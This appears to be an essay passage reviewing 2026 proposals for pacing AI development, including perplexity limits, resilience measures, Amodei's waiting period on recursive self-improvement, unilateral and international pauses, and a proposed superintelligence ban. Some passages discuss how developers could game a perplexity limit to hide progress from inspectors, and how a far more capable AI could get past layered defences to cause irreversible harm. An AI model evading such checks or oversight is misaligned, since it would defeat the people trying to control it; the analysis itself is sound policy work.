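In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tries to measure how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress by comparing open-weight models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a year under a perplexity limit would still bring about six months of progress, with a range of four to nine. Ivanov is not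 at all sure that the result applies to those companies. Six months may be too low, because companies that could improve their models only through later training would presumably work harder at it.

It is easy to underestimate how much developers could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 2, and one symbol makes up 1% of the text. If the developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in a million instead of one half wherever it appears, the model's perplexity rises to about 2.28. At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide some ten months of progress, and the model would be almost as useful as before. Inspectors would probably catch such a crude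 trick, but there are many subtler ones.

Honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores too. Models predict text in pieces called tokens, and each company splits text differently. If each word is one token and a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If another company splits every word into two tokens and its model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, it predicts words equally well, but its perplexity is 2. Developers could avoid this problem by scoring whole passages, as long as they agreed on the passages and none had trained on them.

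Pachocki acknowledged that comparing companies is a problem and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some text is unpredictable no matter how clever the reader is, so perplexity has a floor. Without knowing where that floor is, developers can't tell whether the next small drop in perplexity would bring a slightly better model or a vastly better one.

Larsen and colleagues think a simple version of the limit, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI. That seems about right. The limit would be most useful alongside tests of what finished models can do, because a company would then gain less by moving its effort from one stage of training to another.

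### Resilience instead of triggers

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely much less on spotting the right moment to act. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They know that others expect superintelligence soon, and they don't think the disagreement will be settled in time to help policymakers. So they look for measures that would be worth having whichever side is right.

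Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Their suggestions include more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Much of this overlaps with the list by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who are much more worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose measures that make sense only under one forecast and do damage under the others. Their main example is confining powerful AI to a few organisations, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on those few never making a mistake.

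Putting defences outside the model also has a practical advantage. When someone asks a model to write a friendly email about an invoice, the request usually doesn't show whether the recipient is a customer or a fraud victim. The recipient's email provider has more information, because it can see who sent the message and where the links lead. A filter there works against every model, including open-weight ones that no developer can recall, and it works regardless of whether Anthropic's speed-up in July was 1.9 or 2.1.

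The usual reply is that society can't recover from everything. Banks learn from each hack, so later ones do less damage, but after extinction no one would be left to learn. A dictatorship backed by AI might be just as permanent. A gradual loss of control would pose a different problem, because there might never be a shock to recover from.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reasonable partial answer, which is that an AI or its user would still have to get through ordinary systems, such as laboratories, banks and military networks, to do something irreversible, and people can defend those systems. If an attack has to get past four independent defences that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. People can build these defences without forecasting when highly capable AI will arrive or how much harm it could do.

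But if the attacker is so much more capable that each defence stops only half of its attempts, one in sixteen gets past all four. That is 625 times as many as before, even though every defence is still in place. Defenders could keep up if they had AI as good as the attacker's, and with a slow takeoff they probably would. With a fast one, they might be months behind when such a delay mattered most. Resilience is worth having under every forecast, but relying on it alone to prevent irreversible harm means betting that takeoff will be slow.

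## Delays and pauses proposed in 2026

People who don't want to rely on a slow takeoff can try to slow AI down. Proposals from 2026 range from developing tools for a future slowdown to outlawing superintelligence. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the basic case for restraint: making each new level of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the work, and developers who move on too soon may build something that destroys humanity. He thinks people who accept this possibility but oppose slowing down are in effect planning to die in those cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He sees the hard questions as whether restraint is feasible, especially between countries, and whether it could do more harm than good.

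### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which is much less than asking for a slowdown. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong, because it lets people slow down if they get better evidence that they need to.

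Someone can support the letter's proposal without knowing when AGI will arrive or thinking that catastrophe is likely. If AGI comes in 2050, governments will have developed the tools earlier than necessary, and if AI turns out to be harmless, they need never use them. If China refuses to take part, the tools will be less useful, but the United States could still apply some of them to its own companies. The proposal looks weakest if AGI arrives very early. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, and tools that took three years to develop would be ready about two years after that.

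### Amodei's plan

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. But a few days later, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Donald Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

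On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

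The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have for years used it for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data.

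Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Some on the left are also suspicious of the companies but don't share his opposition to rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

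The charge is reasonable about costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. But Amodei leaves out two protections that an industry writing its own rules would normally want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. The wait would also burden the companies with the best models most. Even if Anthropic benefits from the plan, legislators still have to judge whether the rules would make AI safer.

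Amodei assumes that fully automated AI research is near, that careful work can make the risks "very small", and that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down a little. If the first assumption is wrong, little is lost, because companies could still sell a new model during the wait. The second assumption matters more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. If he is right, a delay of a few months will be far too short.

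### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months.

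The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. During the six weeks, its staff can keep working with their best existing model, losing only the extra help the new one would have given them. If the new model made research 6% faster, the 42 days of work would take 39.6 days with it, so the company would lose 2.4 days. The training run in January can also use anything the researchers learn in the meantime.

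That estimate depends heavily on how much better the new model is. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would mean losing 21 days. Anthropic could also lose customers to a rival with a better model, so a delay can be expensive for the company even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much this wait and a longer one would delay superintelligence. Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones and assume the wait applies throughout the takeoff.

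| Wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | Not estimated separately | Not estimated separately | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | Not estimated |

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so each wait delays research by 20 days. Over six generations, the delay adds up to 120 days.

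Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not provide that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require waiting almost six months after every model. Even 126 days may be too long for American companies to accept on their own, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. But Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat too.

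In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, when the only safe thing to do was stop. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the 50 to 85. The comparison works well for people who don't know where the danger begins. But slowing down helps if the driver can see far enough ahead to brake in time, and stopping helps only if the fog clears or someone finds another road, which for AI means using the time to learn something.

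Anthropic's delay may be worth more than the two or three days it adds before highly capable AI arrives. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to safety projects. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Nobody knows how much that work will reduce the risk, but it is a better measure of the delay's value than the change in the arrival date.

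### One company stopping alone

Some employees of AI companies want to go further. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) summarises a report by Madison Mills of Axios, who spoke to more than two dozen sources about unease at the leading companies. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones entirely.

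The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects to asking one company to stop whatever the others do. His post "Against SURA" coined the acronym for this position, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. It says that safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals carry on, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if other countries do not. Alexander complains that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

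Alexander agrees that a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best, but he thinks it probably won't happen. A large share of humanity's chances therefore depends on what he calls Plan C, which covers everything else. In the version that interests him most, safety-minded companies build up a lead and then pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous. They use the lead to make one AI as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. They couldn't do this if they had stopped years earlier, because they would no longer have a lead.

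Racing to build that lead could also bring dangerous AI sooner. Suppose it gives the safety-minded companies three more months at the end but makes dangerous AI arrive nine months earlier. The world then loses nine months of earlier preparation and gains three later ones. That could still be worthwhile if Bostrom is right that safety research goes much faster once the dangerous system exists, but the companies would have to stop at that point, when their largest profits are in sight.

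Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds this plan uncomfortably close to openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. In both cases, people decide that they are the good guys and so must build dangerous AI first. Any company or country can reason this way about itself, and if they all do, they all race. According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one.

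Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with others. Its researchers would move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

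This largely answers Alexander's objection, because the company gives up only part of its lead. Suppose it loses three months of lead if others don't join, but everyone gets a two-year pause if they do. If a month of lead and a month of shared pause are worth the same, the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance that others will join is above 3/27, or about 11%. The required chance rises if a month of lead is worth more, and the trial is much harder to justify if the company has only three months' lead.

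They also disagree about what is easier to ask of a company. Irving says a promise to stop if others stop isn't strictly easier to ask for, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing or would do, which companies tend not to do. That is a good point, but his own proposal has the same difficulty when the company decides whether to resume. A rival might stop its largest training run while continuing smaller ones, and a company losing sales would be tempted to conclude that nobody had joined. It could reduce the temptation by announcing a review date and saying in advance which training runs each rival would have to stop to count as having joined.

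Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that people need to prepare for the failure of a global pause. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help on balance even if a global pause fails.

A company that announces a conditional pause is assuming that the danger is close and serious and that it can persuade its rivals to pause too. If they don't, it resumes, having lost some months. A company that stops unconditionally stays stopped even if its rivals continue, so a less careful company may take the lead for good. If dangerous AI is still twenty years away, either kind of pause will mostly cost the company revenue, and may leave it with less influence when a pause would matter more.

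### An international slowdown

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A from *AI 2040*. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down.

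His reason is that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If safety research needs five extra years and the lead is six to twelve months, the United States can supply only 10% to 20% of that time on its own. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks even five years might be far too few. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, or knowing whether AI systems can suffer, may depend on philosophical problems that could take decades to solve.

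Opponents often object that China would race ahead, but that is an objection to pausing alone. Alexander mocks this confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a joint pause with China and the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The supporter says there are real worries to discuss instead, such as China refusing to agree or secretly breaking the agreement. The pause would apply only to training new models, so people could keep using existing chatbots.

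Secret cheating is probably the biggest of these worries. Carlsmith thinks governments have some leverage over computing power, because frontier AI needs a lot of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Research into better methods is much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more useful. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a secret data centre with a hundredth of the power needed today could reach that ability in a little over four years, provided its owners knew the best methods. A pause would presumably slow those improvements, but a treaty that worked well at first could still be weak by its fifth year.

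Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which allows the next step once it is safe enough. Countries that don't trust each other may manage to halt together, but to approve a new model together, they might have to show each other its algorithms and other valuable secrets. Negotiators could postpone the question of how to approve new models, but if the halt doesn't hold for long, they will need to settle it quickly.

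Restraint can make things worse in other ways. An international project with the only permission to build advanced AI would concentrate power, which again raises the danger of hegemony. Democracies might hold back while an authoritarian government didn't. A clumsy slowdown could also cause a backlash that made later safety rules harder to pass. And progress could speed up suddenly when a pause ended. If the supply of chips doubled each year during a two-year ban on large training runs, developers would restart with four times the computing power, and society would have to adapt to a large change all at once.

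Whether a deal is worth these dangers depends heavily on how severe the risk from AI is. If the risk is small, a long slowdown would mainly delay medicines and other benefits. If AGI is decades away, an immediate halt would come too early, although inspectors and verification methods would still be useful later. If China would cheat successfully, signing could be worse than continuing carefully. A deal makes most sense to someone who expects superintelligence soon, thinks alignment will take years longer, and believes each side can detect the other's cheating before it matters.

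### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise some of today's AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

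A law banning only superintelligence would do very little harm if nobody could build it before 2050, because it would forbid something that didn't exist. The pause and the list of precursor traits would take effect much sooner. They make sense if superintelligence is close and likely to be disastrous, and if work on it has to stop well before anyone succeeds. If it is far away or controllable, they would delay useful systems for little benefit.

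The bill also depends on other countries, because Congress can't stop Chinese companies on its own. Supporters could reasonably see a domestic ban as a way to start negotiations, much as Lifland sees an early pause. If the negotiations failed, Congress would have to change the law before American companies could resume, which is much harder than ending Irving's voluntary trial.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the feedback loop more directly, but it would need a definition of recursive self-improvement. Banning any use of AI to improve AI would outlaw the mundane jobs that Amodei describes, but if the ban applied only when no human was involved, companies could easily avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

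### Whether a pause would end

Some people, including Bostrom, fear that a pause could become entrenched and last far longer than intended. An agency created to enforce it would have staff whose jobs depended on the pause continuing, and politicians might find it safer to renew the ban than to take the blame for lifting it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, sees the danger in financial markets. On this view, recent progress has come mostly from a huge increase in investment, which depends on momentum. If investors lost confidence during a pause, it would be difficult to raise the money again, and AI would advance only as fast as chips improved. The result would be an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk.

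Katja Grace strongly disagrees with the fear that AI development, once paused, might not restart for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she says this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

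An AI winter is much more likely than a permanent end to AI progress. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered both times. Still, people who died during twenty years without much progress would miss the benefits of any later advances, which is why Bostrom's timing model gives such different results when it includes only people alive today.

The dispute is partly about how good life would be without superintelligence. Suppose a pause cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but might prevent superintelligence forever. If a future without superintelligence is half as good as one with it, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 10.5%. If a future without superintelligence is worth nothing, the limit falls to about 5.3%. Someone who thinks ordinary progress could make life nearly as good could accept a much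 higher chance of a permanent pause.

A single pause is unlikely to cause both a severe AI winter and a large, sudden jump in progress when it ends. Progress could restart very quickly if companies keep buying chips during the pause, but if investors leave, fewer chips will build up and AI will restart slowly.

Legislators could lower the risk of entrenchment by making a pause expire after, say, two years unless they voted to renew it. Agencies and politicians would then have to justify continuing it. But every developer would know when the pause might end and could spend the two years preparing to race.
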